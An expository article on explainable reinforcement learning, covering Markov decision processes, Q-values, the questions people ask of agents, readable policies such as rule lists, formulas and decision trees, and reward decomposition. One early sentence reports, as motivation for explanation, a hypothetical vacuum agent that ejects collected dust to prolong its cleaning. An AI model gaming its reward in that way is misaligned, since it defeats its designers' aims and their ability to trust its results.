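# Explaining reinforcement learning agents: which questions each kind of agent can answer, and how long the answers stay true

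## Reinforcement learning agents and the six questions people ask about them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to make decisions by trying actions and receiving rewards, without being told which action is right. Engineers have used it to build systems that beat strong human players at Go, chess and poker, and researchers are exploring it for driving, robotics and planning medical treatment. Many of these agents store what they have learned in a neural network, which has too many parameters for anyone to read the agent's reasons from them. Researchers in explainable reinforcement learning try to make such agents understandable to people.

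An agent can score well and still be unfit for use. The reward may capture the designer's aim badly. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a vacuum cleaner that ejects the dust it has collected, which prolongs its cleaning time. Even a sensible reward leaves out harms that nobody knows how to write as a formula, such as the harm done when the agent fails in conditions that differ from training. So people ask how the agent works, why it took some action, or how to make it take another. Bekkemoen (2023), in *Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL)*, reviewed 189 studies and recorded which of these questions each group of methods can answer.

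### States, rewards and Q-values

A hypothetical delivery robot at a junction follows one rule: if the barrier is down and the battery is above 20%, take the long route; otherwise, take the short one. The barrier is down and the battery is at 60%, so the robot takes the long route.

The state is what the robot observes (the position of the barrier and the charge in the battery). Taking one route or the other is an action. After each action, the robot arrives in a new state and receives a reward, a number its designers have tied to outcomes they want, such as a delivered parcel, or don't want, such as a flat battery. The rule is the robot's policy. It is deterministic because it gives one action for every state, whereas a stochastic policy gives the probability of each action.

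Researchers write such a problem down as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function $r(s,a)$, a transition function $p(s' \mid s,a)$ that gives the probability of each next state $s'$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The word "Markov" stands for an assumption: the next state depends on the current state and action, and on nothing earlier. An agent that starts in state $s_0$ and follows policy $\pi$ passes through a chain of states and actions, a trajectory $\tau$, with probability

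$$p(\tau \mid \pi) = p_0(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\,\pi(a_t\mid s_t).$$

The last factor is part of the agent, but the other two are part of the world. A change in either of those two alters what the agent will experience, so explanations can go out of date.

The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible over the whole trajectory. Since the future is uncertain, the quantity to maximise is an average over trajectories, the expected return:

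$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\, r(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

The factor $\gamma^t$ shrinks a reward that arrives $t$ steps from now. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 counts in full if it comes immediately and for about 0.35 if it comes ten steps later. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) covers the extremes. At $\gamma = 0$, only the immediate reward counts, and the agent may never walk over to an object that gives a reward on arrival. At $\gamma = 1$, in a task without end, the sum of rewards can grow without limit. When $\gamma$ is below 1, the sum stays finite. A constant reward $R$ at every step adds up to $R/(1-\gamma)$, which is $10R$ at 0.9 and $100R$ at 0.99. Bekkemoen lists several reasons for discounting, including mathematical convenience and the preference of humans and animals for early rewards. The discount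 factor matters for explanations because it determines how distant a consequence can be and still affect the agent's choice.

The expected return grades a whole policy. To grade a single action, researchers use the Q-value, which the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines as the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on:

$$Q_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\,r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots \,\big|\, s_0=s,\ a_0=a\,\big].$$

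At the junction, the robot's Q-values are 5.3 for the long route and 4.0 for the short one, so the long route is better by 1.3 in whatever units the designers chose for reward. Each Q-value is a total, so the two values alone do not show whether the difference comes from time, energy or the risk of a blocked path.

Q-values of this kind are usually estimates. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, gives the rule by which a common algorithm, Q-learning, improves them after each step:

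$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right).$$

The bracket holds the gap between what the agent has just experienced (the reward $r$, plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state) and what it had expected. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how much of that gap the update closes. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.1 and the robot tries the short route once, and the experience comes to 5.0 instead of the expected 4.0. The estimate for the short route then rises to 4.1. The long route remains the better choice, but by a slightly smaller margin. Gajcin and Dusparic warn that such estimates can be inexact and are hard to compare between agents, and this caution applies to every explanation that quotes them.

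### Why explaining a sequence of choices differs from explaining one classification

Most work on explaining machine learning was developed for supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples that come with the right answer. A typical program labels photographs, each unrelated to the one before. One can explain a label by pointing to the parts of the photograph that influenced it.

Many methods for explaining supervised models also work on reinforcement learning agents. Gajcin and Dusparic observe that a neural network that maps a state to an action looks, from outside, just like one that maps an image to a label. Researchers have therefore applied saliency maps, which highlight the influential parts of an input, to game-playing agents with few changes. They have done the same with LIME and SHAP, which score how much each input feature contributed to an output.

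These methods leave out everything beyond the present moment. Gajcin and Dusparic illustrate the gap with a small grid world, where an agent must pick up a key of any colour and bring it to the lock of the same colour. Some squares are ice, and stepping on one carries a small chance of a large penalty. The agent moves right, and a user asks why. One good answer is a past event, that the agent picked up the blue key some moves ago. Another is its future destination, the blue lock. A third is its objectives, because it crosses the ice to put speed above safety. A map of influential squares on the current screen would not give any of these answers in full.

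Under the Markov assumption, a policy takes only the current state as its input, so a complete account of how that state led to the action fully explains the mechanism. The key-carrying agent, for example, does not need to remember picking up the key if the state already records that it holds one. But someone who asks "why" often wants to know what the action is for, and that depends on the rewards that came later in training and shaped the mechanism. Bekkemoen similarly argues that even when a policy is simple enough to read, inspection alone does not show how the past or future bears on the choice, because the formalism only requires the agent to react to the current state. Agents with an internal memory are a harder case because the past enters their decisions directly.

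When a reward arrives many steps after the action that earned it, the agent has to work out which action to credit. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes this difficulty as credit assignment. A person who wants to know why a delivery went wrong has much the same problem.

The data also differ from those in supervised learning, which usually assumes that examples are independent draws from one fixed source. An agent's actions determine which states it meets next, and *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) notes that they therefore shape its future data. A robot that always takes the long route learns nothing new about the short one. Reinforcement learning also has no natural counterpart to a labelled training set, so explanation methods that search such a set for similar cases need adapting.

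### The six questions

Bekkemoen uses six questions to describe what an explanation is for. The junction supplies an answer to each.

| Question | What an answer supplies | Answer for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| How does the agent work? | An account of its behaviour as a whole | The full rule about barrier and battery |
| What did it do, or what will it do? | A description of past or predicted actions | It will take the long route |
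| Why did it do that? | The grounds for one action | The barrier is down and the battery is above 20% |
| Why did it not do something else? | The difference between its action and the one the person expected | It takes the short route only if the barrier is up or the battery is at 20% or below, and neither holds |
| What would it do if something changed? | Its action in a hypothetical situation | With the battery at 15%, it would take the short route |
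| How can I get it to do something else? | A change that would produce the wanted action | Raise the barrier, and it will take the short route |

Earlier versions of the list appear in research on explaining software in general. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI Systems* (Mohseni et al., 2018) has nearly the same six questions, but with "what else" in place of "what". A "what else" explanation shows the user training examples similar to the case at hand. Bekkemoen's version suits agents better because they have no training set of that kind, and a person working beside a robot will want to know what it is about to do.

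The boundaries between the questions are less firm than the table suggests. *Questioning the AI* (2020), a study of how designers of AI products handle explanation, reports from its informants that users tend to ask "why" after something has surprised them. Following earlier work on human explanation, it adds that such a question often implies "why not the event I expected?" One informant found that a tool could attribute a forecast of poor sales to a garment's boot cut, but she then needed to ask a "what if" question, whether a skinny cut would have changed the forecast. Similarly, a dispatcher who asks why the robot took the long route probably expected it to take the short one. The answer "because the barrier is down" helps only if the dispatcher also knows that the robot would have taken the short route had the barrier been up.

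An answer to "why not" is a contrastive explanation. The term "counterfactual explanation" is used less consistently. Bekkemoen applies it to both "what if" and "how to", while Mohseni et al. apply it only to "how to". Someone asking "what if" supplies a change and wants to know the resulting action, while someone asking "how to" supplies the action and wants to know what change would lead to it. "How to" questions are usually harder to answer because they require a search through possible changes, and some changes that would produce the action are useless in practice. For example, draining the battery to 20% would also make the robot take the short route, but that wouldn't help a dispatcher.

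"How to" questions are also ambiguous, since Mohseni et al. allow the answer to be an adjustment to the input or to the system itself. Raising the barrier changes the robot's situation but not its policy, while retraining the robot with a different reward changes its policy and therefore its behaviour at other junctions. Bekkemoen's wording, "given the current state", fits the first, narrower kind of request. What a person is asking for depends partly on their job, since a dispatcher may control the barrier but not the training.

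Two answers to the same question can differ in content, so Bekkemoen adds two marks. The first records whether an explanation covers the short-term and long-term consequences of an action, meaning what happens a few steps later or at the end of the task. The second records whether it uses the model of the environment, meaning the transition and reward functions. (Elsewhere in the field, "model" often means the agent's neural network, and a "model-agnostic" method works on any agent.) "The barrier is down and the battery is above 20%" gets neither mark. "The long route has an expected return of 5.3 against 4.0" refers to the future, but only as a number. An answer based on how long a lowered barrier usually stays down would use the transition function.

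The robot's rule shows why the marks are useful. When the barrier is down and the battery is low, the rule sends the robot towards the closed barrier. Waiting there may use less charge than taking the long way round, or the policy may simply be bad. We can use the rule to answer "what if" perfectly in this case, but not to tell which of these explanations is right.

Explanations also vary in how much behaviour they cover. A local explanation, such as "barrier down, battery at 60%, therefore the long route", accounts for one decision. A global explanation, such as the complete rule, accounts for all of the agent's behaviour. The division is a matter of degree, since Bekkemoen counts a method as local if its explanation holds for a few states. Bekkemoen also separates local methods that describe consequences from those that use only the immediate context. Mohseni et al. consider local explanations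 less overwhelming for novices and suitable for investigating odd cases. They also cite research in which users built up a picture of the whole system from individual cases, so answering a "how" question does not always require a global explanation.

### Three kinds of explainable agent

An interpretable agent has a policy that people can read. Before training, the developer picks a simple form, such as a set of rules, a decision tree, a short program, a logical formula or a mathematical expression, and the agent learns a policy in that form. The policy itself serves as the explanation, so no separate one is needed. The delivery robot is interpretable as long as the rule about barrier and battery actually controls it.

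Bekkemoen calls an agent intrinsically explainable if developers have altered it before or during training so that it yields explanations. Its core may still be a neural network that nobody can read. A developer might add an attention module, which weights parts of the input and so produces a saliency map with each decision. Other methods change the problem instead of the network, for instance by merging many states into a few so that there are fewer situations to inspect. Because the alteration is part of the learning process, it can affect how well the agent performs, and adding it to an existing agent requires new training or fine-tuning.

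Post hoc methods explain a trained agent without changing it. An analyst may blur parts of the input and watch how the action changes, pick out the states where a wrong choice would have the worst consequences, or train a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the agent. Bekkemoen describes the typical customer as a company that has paid for an agent, is satisfied with its performance, and now has to show that it is safe. Suppose a neural network drove the delivery robot, and an analyst fitted a small decision tree to its recorded choices. The tree might contain the same rule about barrier and battery, but it would only describe the robot's behaviour, and could be wrong in places, while the network would still control the robot.

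Most authors use "intrinsic" for what Bekkemoen calls "interpretable." Puiutta and Veith (2020), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, the first survey of the field, define an intrinsic model as one built to be understandable by restricting its complexity. Gajcin and Dusparic give linear models and decision trees as examples, and Saulières uses the word for policies that are interpretable by design. Bekkemoen uses different terms because he treats interpretability as passive, something a person finds on inspection, and explainability as active, something the system provides. He also wanted to separate methods that require new training from methods that do not, since a person with a finished agent can use only the latter.

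Swapping one word for another does not, however, translate between the schemes. The surveys file some of the same lines of work quite differently:

| Method | Puiutta and Veith | Bekkemoen |
|---|---|---|
| Policies written as fuzzy rules | Intrinsic | Interpretable agent |
| Policies found by genetic programming | Post hoc | Interpretable agent |
| Programs that imitate a trained neural network | Intrinsic | Post hoc |
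| Hierarchies of subtasks with labels in human language | Intrinsic | Intrinsic explainability |
| Separate Q-values for each type of reward | Post hoc | Intrinsic explainability |

A claim such as "intrinsic methods are more faithful" can therefore be true in one survey and doubtful in another. The imitating programs in the table, for example, can be called intrinsic because people can read them, or post hoc because they copy networks that people can't read. The right label depends on whether the operator deploys the program or keeps the network and uses the program to explain it.

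### How Bekkemoen assembled the evidence

Bekkemoen searched five databases (ACM Digital Library, DBLP, IEEE Xplore, ScienceDirect and Web of Science) for peer-reviewed studies in English, mainly from 2017 to the middle of 2022. He screened the studies alone, but he reassessed some later to check that his verdicts were consistent and discussed uncertain ones with a third party. Two rounds of screening left 136 studies, and following citations backwards and forwards from those added another 53. More than a quarter of the final 189 therefore came from outside the keyword search, which suggests that the field's vocabulary varied too much for any search string to find all the relevant studies.

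Of the 189 studies, 18 concern interpretable agents, 61 intrinsic explainability and 112 post hoc explanation. These figures add up to 191 because some studies fall into more than one category. The 18 understates how much work exists on readable policies, because Bekkemoen left out studies in which explainability was a by-product of some other aim. He says this rule shrinks the interpretable category. Saulières, whose survey covers more than 250 papers up to 2024 and includes work with other aims, counts 54 on policies that are understandable by their form. Excluding the 20 on hierarchical policies, which Bekkemoen places largely under intrinsic explainability, leaves 34.

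He also excluded multi-agent work. The review covers the lone robot at its junction but not a fleet of robots learning to share one corridor, where one robot may take a detour because of what another is doing.

Unlike the counts, the links between methods and questions are Bekkemoen's judgments, made category by category from his reading of what the methods produce. A tick under "why" means that a category offers an explanation of that type. Only a study with users can establish whether the explanation helps people understand the agent. Saulières reports that researchers still have no agreed taxonomy, and sorts the same field by whether a method explains a policy, a sequence of interactions or a single action.

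## The case for agents whose policy can be read directly

The main argument for interpretable agents is that the policy is its own explanation, so the explanation cannot misdescribe the agent. Bekkemoen endorses this argument. He also cites an earlier review in which Wells and Bednarz (2021) listed the shortage of inherently interpretable methods as one of the field's weaknesses.

### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

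Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that courts, hospitals and others who make high-stakes decisions should use readable models, whatever the type of machine learning, instead of black boxes with explanations attached. She defines a black box as a model that is too complicated for anyone to understand, or one whose owner keeps it secret.

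She argues that if an explanation agreed with the black box in every case, people could use it instead of the black box. An explanation of a model that people still need must therefore be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and the user cannot tell which. The problem is worse for an agent, because it makes many decisions in a row. If the errors were independent, a 90% accurate explanation would match all of ten successive decisions only about 35% of the time.

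A surrogate that matches all of a model's predictions can still explain them incorrectly, because two models can reach the same predictions in different ways. Rudin imagines a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race in her data, so a surrogate could imitate the model by using race, and the resulting explanation would cite a factor the model never used.

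Many developers accept a black box because they believe that readable models perform worse. Rudin calls this a myth where the data are structured and the features meaningful. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate the risk of rearrest. It draws on more than 130 factors, yet a list of three rules about age, sex and past offences predicts about equally well on data from Broward County, Florida. An algorithm called CORELS found the list by searching for the rule list $f$ that minimises

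$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[f \text{ misclassifies case } i] + \lambda \cdot \text{size}(f).$$

The second term penalizes length. With $\lambda = 0.01$, another rule is worth adding only if it reduces error by at least one percentage point. Searches like this are computationally hard in the worst case. Rudin concedes that readable models can take more expertise and effort to build, but she thinks the effort is worthwhile when a flawed model could deprive someone of their freedom. She suggests that regulators could forbid black boxes for certain decisions when an equally good readable model exists. A milder option would be to require developers of black boxes to report how accurate the readable alternatives are.

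The claim that explanations must be wrong holds only for explanations that try to reproduce the whole model. A statement such as "It would have taken the short route if the barrier had been up" can be true of a neural network without reproducing the network. Rudin's evidence also comes from single predictions on tabular data, so it does not show that agents acting over many steps can be readable without performing worse. Evidence for that has to come from actual readable policies.

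### Rules, formulas, logic and programs

Mountain car is a standard test for such policies. A car sits in a valley with an engine too weak to drive straight up the hill, so the agent has to rock it back and forth to gain speed.

Hein, Hentschel and colleagues (2016), in *Particle Swarm Optimization for Generating Interpretable Fuzzy Reinforcement Learning Policies*, write the policy as fuzzy rules. One of their rules, as Bekkemoen quotes it, amounts to this: if the car is on the right slope and moving fast to the right, accelerate to the right. The rule is fuzzy because its condition can hold to a degree. Each rule $i$ has a membership $m_i(s)$, which is highest at the rule's own centre and falls towards 0 as the state moves away, and a recommended output $o_i$. The policy blends the recommendations:

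$$\pi(s) = \tanh\left(\alpha\,\frac{\sum_i m_i(s)\,o_i}{\sum_i m_i(s)}\right).$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how sharply the action responds. Suppose one rule applies to degree 0.8 and outputs +1, while another applies to degree 0.2 and outputs −1. The weighted average is 0.6, and with $\alpha = 1$ the action is about 0.54. A reader can easily grasp a fuzzy policy in outline but needs a calculator to find the exact action. Hein and colleagues designed their method for industrial plants, where trial and error is dangerous, so they first fitted a model of the plant to recorded data and tested candidate policies on it. They began with as few rules as possible and added more until the policy performed well enough.

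A policy can also be a short formula. Landajuela and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering symbolic policies with deep reinforcement learning*, train a neural network to write formulas, score each formula by using it as a policy, and reward the network for its best ones. The network only does the searching, and the formula controls the agent. For mountain car, Bekkemoen gives the result as

$$a = \frac{0.62}{\log(s_2)},$$

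where $s_2$ is the car's velocity and $a$ the force on it. Reading this formula is enough to find a mistake in it. In the standard version of the task the velocity never exceeds 0.07, so the logarithm is negative and the formula pushes left whenever the car rolls right. That is braking. Yet *Interpretable Policies for Reinforcement Learning by Genetic Programming* (2017) reports that a policy of a single term, which simply pushes in the direction of travel, gets the car to the top. The printed formula has evidently lost a minus sign. With the sign restored, the push is about 0.13 at a velocity of 0.01 and 0.21 at 0.05. The formula also has a gap, because the logarithm of a negative number is not a real number. To know what happens when the car rolls left, the reader has to know how the software treats that case. A wrong sign among the thousands of weights in a neural network would be much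 harder to spot.

While formulas and fuzzy rules work with measurements, first-order logic describes objects and their properties, so one rule can cover any number of objects. A hypothetical rule such as "take a route if it is open and leads to the depot" works at a junction with two routes or with five. *Neural Logic Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Luo, 2019) uses logic because neural policies are hard to interpret and often fail in environments that differ only slightly from the one used in training. Its method gives candidate rules adjustable weights and uses ordinary gradient-based training to select among them. *Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning with First-Order Logic* (Kimura and colleagues, 2021) applies a similar idea to text. A parser turns each observation into facts and sorts words into classes, so that "east" and "west" both count as directions. The facts feed a layer of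 AND gates, which feed a single OR gate, so the learned policy reads as a list of alternatives, each with its conditions.

Programs add loops, which let a short text describe a long stretch of behaviour. In *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies*, Trivedi and colleagues (2021) use Karel, a small language for steering a robot around a grid, with actions such as "move" and "turn left" and tests such as whether the square in front is clear. Searching directly through programs is difficult because changing one word can alter the behaviour completely. They therefore first train a network to turn programs into points in a continuous space and back, where programs that behave alike lie close together. They then look for a good policy by sampling points, decoding them into programs, running the programs, and moving the search towards the points whose programs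 earned the most reward.

The search found programs that solve a stair-climbing task and a maze, but it failed on other tasks. In one, the robot has to top up markers along a row, and the program repeats the same routine exactly three times, which is the average number of markers in the row. A reader can predict that it will fall short when there are four. Another, a harvesting task, needs one loop inside another, but the search produced only a fixed list of actions.

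### Training a decision tree by gradient descent

Decision trees are harder to train than they look. Neural networks learn by following a gradient, which measures how a small change to each number in the model would affect the result. The robot's rule is a tree with two splits, one on whether the barrier is down and one on whether the battery is above 20%. Moving that threshold from 20% to 20.1% usually changes no decision, so there is no gradient to follow. One way round this is to train a network first and then copy its choices into a tree, which is a post hoc method.

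Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, train the tree itself by making its splits soft. Instead of sending a state down one branch, each split assigns a weight to the "yes" branch:

$$\mu(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k(w\cdot x - c)}}.$$

The vector $x$ holds the state's features, $w$ their weights, $c$ the threshold, and $k$ the steepness of the change from no to yes. The "no" branch gets the remaining $1-\mu(x)$. With one split, the probability of an action is

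$$\pi(a\mid x) = \mu(x)\,p_{\text{yes}}(a) + (1-\mu(x))\,p_{\text{no}}(a).$$

Suppose the barrier is down and the robot's battery split has $c = 20$ and $k = 0.1$. The "yes" leaf chooses the long route with probability 0.9, and the "no" leaf chooses it with probability 0.1. At a charge of 60%, the "yes" branch has a weight of 0.98, and the robot takes the long route with probability 0.89. At 25%, the weight is 0.62 and the probability is 0.60. A small shift in the threshold now changes these probabilities slightly, so training can adjust the threshold. Silva and colleagues use a policy gradient method, which makes actions more likely in proportion to the rewards that follow them. One update changes the thresholds, feature weights and leaves throughout the tree.

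They also tested whether Q-learning would work instead, using a chain of four states in which the best threshold is 2.5. They looked for values at which the updates cancel out, since training can get stuck there. Q-learning had five such points, only one of them at the best threshold. The policy gradient had one, at about 2.465 or 2.535 depending on the starting state. This small example doesn't prove the result in general, but it explains why they chose the policy gradient.

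A soft tree is not yet readable, because each split mixes several features and every leaf influences every decision. After training, Silva and colleagues keep only the most heavily weighted feature at each split, rescale the threshold to match, replace the smooth curve with a yes-or-no test, and leave one action in each leaf. The table gives the average rewards before and after this conversion. In cart pole the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and in lunar lander it lands a spacecraft. In the wildfire task it steers drones towards two spreading fires, and in the StarCraft II task it hunts enemy units.

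| Task | Soft tree | Readable tree |
|---|---|---|
| Cart pole | 500 | 499.5 |
| Lunar lander | 97.9 | −88 |
| Wildfire tracking | −32.0 | −36.4 |
| StarCraft II mini-game | 6.6 | 4.2 |

In lunar lander, converting the soft tree into a readable one ruined the policy. An operator who kept the soft tree in control and showed people the readable one would lose the advantage of an interpretable agent, because people would no longer be reading the policy that chooses the actions.

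### Iterative bounding: a problem whose solutions are trees

In *Iterative Bounding MDPs*, Topin, Milani and colleagues (2021) avoid the conversion by changing the problem so that every permitted solution is already a decision tree. A neural network still does the learning.

To do this, they wrap the original decision process in a larger one. Its state contains the original state and, for each feature $i$, a lower bound $l_i$ and an upper bound $h_i$. They scale the features to lie between 0 and 1, so bounds of 0 and 1 mean that the agent has found out nothing about that feature. Besides its ordinary actions, the agent now has information-gathering actions. Each one picks a feature and a fraction $v$, and compares the feature with the cut point

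$$c = l_i + v\,(h_i - l_i).$$

If the feature is at or below $c$, the upper bound drops to $c$. Otherwise the lower bound rises to $c$. Nothing else changes. Each comparison carries a small penalty, 0.01 in most of the experiments, so it is worthwhile only if it improves the agent's choice by more than that. The penalty on length in CORELS works the same way. When the agent takes an ordinary action, the world moves to its next state, the agent receives the usual reward, and all bounds return to 0 and 1.

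Suppose the barrier is down, coded as 1, and the robot's battery is at 0.6. The robot compares the barrier value with 0.5, which narrows its known range to between 0.5 and 1. It then compares the battery level with 0.2, which narrows that range to between 0.2 and 1. After these two comparisons, which carry a total penalty of 0.02, the robot takes the long route.

The method works only if the policy uses the bounds and not the original state. If the network had access to the actual charge, it could skip the comparisons and choose actions in a way nobody can read. When its only input is the bounds, the same comparison results always lead to the same next step, as in a decision tree. To write the tree down, a program gives the network the starting bounds and records its choice. An ordinary action becomes a leaf, while a comparison becomes a split, and the program repeats the procedure for each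 of the two outcomes. The finished tree matches the network's policy exactly, so the developer can discard the network.

The restriction does upset learning. Q-learning judges an action by its reward plus the value of the next state, but after an ordinary action the bounds are always blank, so the network cannot tell a good new situation from a bad one. Topin and colleagues therefore look ahead to $s_{\text{leaf}}$, the next state in which the agent has finished its comparisons and takes an ordinary action. The value that training aims for is

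$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s_{\text{leaf}}, a')$$

after an ordinary action, and

$$\zeta + \gamma_w \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

after a comparison, where $\zeta$ is the penalty and $\gamma_w$ a separate discount factor close to 1. Working out $s_{\text{leaf}}$ each time would roughly double the computation, so they train a second Q-function that sees the full state and estimates these values. It never chooses an action, and the tree remains exact.

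They tested the method on three small tasks. In one, the agent drives 50 units along a three-lane road. The first lane has no potholes but gives 10% less reward per unit. The best variant scored 49.18 out of a possible 50, with trees almost ten levels deep on average. Another variant, with trees about one level deep, scored 45.39, which is only slightly better than the 45 an agent would get by always staying in the first lane.

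*Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) claims that iterative bounding cannot handle most problems because it requires knowledge of the underlying decision process. This seems too strong, since Topin and colleagues trained with standard algorithms that learn from experience. Their method does require limits on every feature, though, and two of the features in cart pole are velocities with no natural limit. When the researchers tried loose limits of 10 in either direction, the trees came out deeper. The 2024 paper proposes a method that needs no wrapped problem and improves a tree step by step, using gradients to guide ordinary tree-fitting techniques.

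### Reading the robot's rule

As a tree, the robot's rule has three leaves:

- barrier up: short route
- barrier down, battery at 20% or below: short route
- barrier down, battery above 20%: long route

To see why the robot chose an action, a reader follows the path through the tree to the leaf. Suppose the barrier is up, the battery is at 10%, and the robot takes the short route. When the barrier is up, the policy does not use the battery level, so a dispatcher who guessed that the robot was saving charge would be wrong.

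To answer "why not", the reader finds the leaves that give the expected action and sees where their paths diverge from the one the robot took. To answer "what if", the reader changes a value and follows the tree again, just as the robot would. To answer "how to", the reader lists the conditions of every leaf with the wanted action and removes those that nobody can or should bring about. This list is complete, whereas a search through a neural network's possible inputs might miss an option.

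Learned decision trees can be read in the same way. In the wildfire task of Silva and colleagues, the tree never sends a drone south or east, because the simulated fires always spread from southeast to northwest. A fire service reading the tree could see at once that the policy is unsuitable for a fire spreading the other way, even if it scored well in the simulator.

Silva and colleagues also asked 15 people to work out what cart-pole policies would do in five states. People were faster with a tree or a rule list than with a neural network and rated both as easier to use, even though the researchers had simplified the network to make the task bearable. When participants saw the full network afterwards, they said they would have given up. People could follow a small tree, but the study did not test whether they understood why the policy was a good one.

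### Where readability runs out

A tree is readable only while it is small. One that is ten levels deep can have 1,024 leaves, and Rudin cites the psychological finding that people can handle about seven items at once. Fuzzy rules get longer with each added feature. In Hein and colleagues' method, every rule has a centre and a width for each feature, plus an output, so a rule contains 5 numbers with two features and 61 with thirty. *Generating Interpretable Fuzzy Controllers using Particle Swarm Optimization and Genetic Programming* (2018) acknowledges that such policies often become unreadable, and proposes a search that selects the useful features as it builds the rules.

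More recent work has made compact policies quick to find. *BASIL* (2025) describes an evolutionary method that solved mountain car in about 38 seconds with five rules containing seven conditions in all. In a single trial run, its average reward was −88.7; the threshold for success is −110. But mountain car has only two features, position and velocity, so the result is weak evidence about tasks with hundreds of features.

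The inputs must also mean something to the reader. Bekkemoen notes that researchers have tested all the interpretable agents in his review on a few understandable features. For StarCraft II, Silva and colleagues replaced the screen with 37 numbers describing the units and reduced the controls to ten commands. When an agent works from a camera, a neural network usually extracts the features, and that network is still a black box. If the delivery robot's network misidentifies a low branch as the barrier, the explanation "the barrier is down" will correctly give the policy's reason even though the barrier at the junction is not down.

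Someone must choose those features, and the choice can affect how well an agent generalises as well as how readable its policy is. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (2025) points out that an agent in Karel observes only the results of tests such as whether the way ahead is clear. It finds that observing less can help an agent cope with unfamiliar problems. Readable programs may therefore generalise well partly because of the inputs people chose for them.

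Finally, as the robot's rule showed, reading a policy does not reveal what the agent expects to happen later. The pothole road is a clearer example because its state contains only the car's position. The agent learns where the potholes are by hitting them, but a tree trained there can refer only to positions and lanes. A reader could predict every lane change without knowing its purpose. Bekkemoen concludes that an interpretable agent needs additional mechanisms to explain the consequences of its actions.

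## The case for building explanations into the agent before training

A readable policy shows which action the agent takes for each observation, but not what outcomes the agent predicts. Developers who build explanations in before training still use a flexible neural network, but they change its structure or training so that people can understand some of the quantities it computes to reach a decision. A delivery robot might forecast delay and damage separately and choose its route from those forecasts. The forecasts are then numbers the robot used, whereas a surrogate model fitted after training may rely on quantities the robot never computed.

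This approach requires control over the agent's design. A finished agent would also have to be retrained, which may change its behaviour. Bekkemoen adds that researchers have tested each modification only with particular training algorithms, so its effect on performance with other algorithms is uncertain.

### One Q-function for each type of reward

Designers often build a reward by adding up several things they care about. For an agent that played the video game Dota 2, the reward combined more than ten quantities, including net worth, kills and deaths. An ordinary agent receives only the total. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, give the agent each part separately. If $C$ is the set of reward types, then

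$$R(s,a)=\sum_{c\in C}R_c(s,a), \qquad Q(s,a)=\sum_{c\in C}Q_c(s,a).$$

The agent learns one Q-function per type and takes the action with the highest sum. For the robot at its junction, the parts might look like this:

| | Delivery | Delay | Damage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long route | 8.0 | −2.5 | −0.2 | 5.3 |
| Short route | 9.0 | −1.0 | −4.0 | 4.0 |
| Difference | −1.0 | −1.5 | +3.8 | +1.3 |

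The bottom row, which Juozapaitis and colleagues call a reward difference explanation and draw as a bar chart, shows why the robot prefers the long route. That route is worse for delivery and delay, but it avoids enough expected damage to outweigh both.

Three bars are easy to take in, but a dozen are not. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore look for the fewest advantages that are enough to justify the choice. Let $\Delta_c$ be the difference for type $c$, and let $d$ be the total size of the chosen action's disadvantages. The positive half of the minimal sufficient explanation is the smallest set of reward types whose differences add up to more than $d$:

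$$\text{MSX}^+=\arg\min_{M\subseteq C}|M| \quad\text{such that}\quad \sum_{c\in M}\Delta_c>d.$$

A program can find this set by adding advantages, largest first, until their sum exceeds $d$. For the robot, $d$ is 1.0 + 1.5 = 2.5. The damage difference of 3.8 exceeds that by itself, so the set contains only damage.

The negative half lists the disadvantages that make every advantage in the positive half necessary. To find them, the program adds up all of those advantages except the smallest, then looks for the fewest disadvantages that together outweigh that sum. Here damage is the only advantage in the positive half, so the sum without it is zero. Either disadvantage alone outweighs that, and the program picks the larger of the two, delay. The dispatcher learns that the robot took the long route to avoid damage, even though that route is slower.

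The role of the negative half is clearer in an example with more reasons. Suppose the damage difference were only +2.0 and a fourth reward type, noise, favoured the long route by 1.2. Neither advantage alone exceeds the total disadvantage of 2.5, so the explanation needs both. Without noise, damage would still outweigh delay alone but not delay and delivery together, so the explanation also includes both disadvantages.

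### Making the parts forecast the same future

The parts are useful only if they describe one and the same future. To update the Q-function for type $c$, Juozapaitis and colleagues first find the next action that is best overall, and then use that action for every type:

$$a^+=\arg\max_{a'}\sum_{c\in C}Q_c(s',a'), \qquad Q_c(s,a)\ \text{moves towards}\ r_c+\gamma\,Q_c(s',a^+).$$

An earlier method, the hybrid reward architecture, calculated the forecast for each type of reward as if the agent's next action would be the best one for that type alone. The robot's damage forecast would then assume that from the next step on it acts only to avoid damage, while its delay forecast would assume that it acts only to save time. No robot could behave in both ways, so the sum of the forecasts would be too optimistic.

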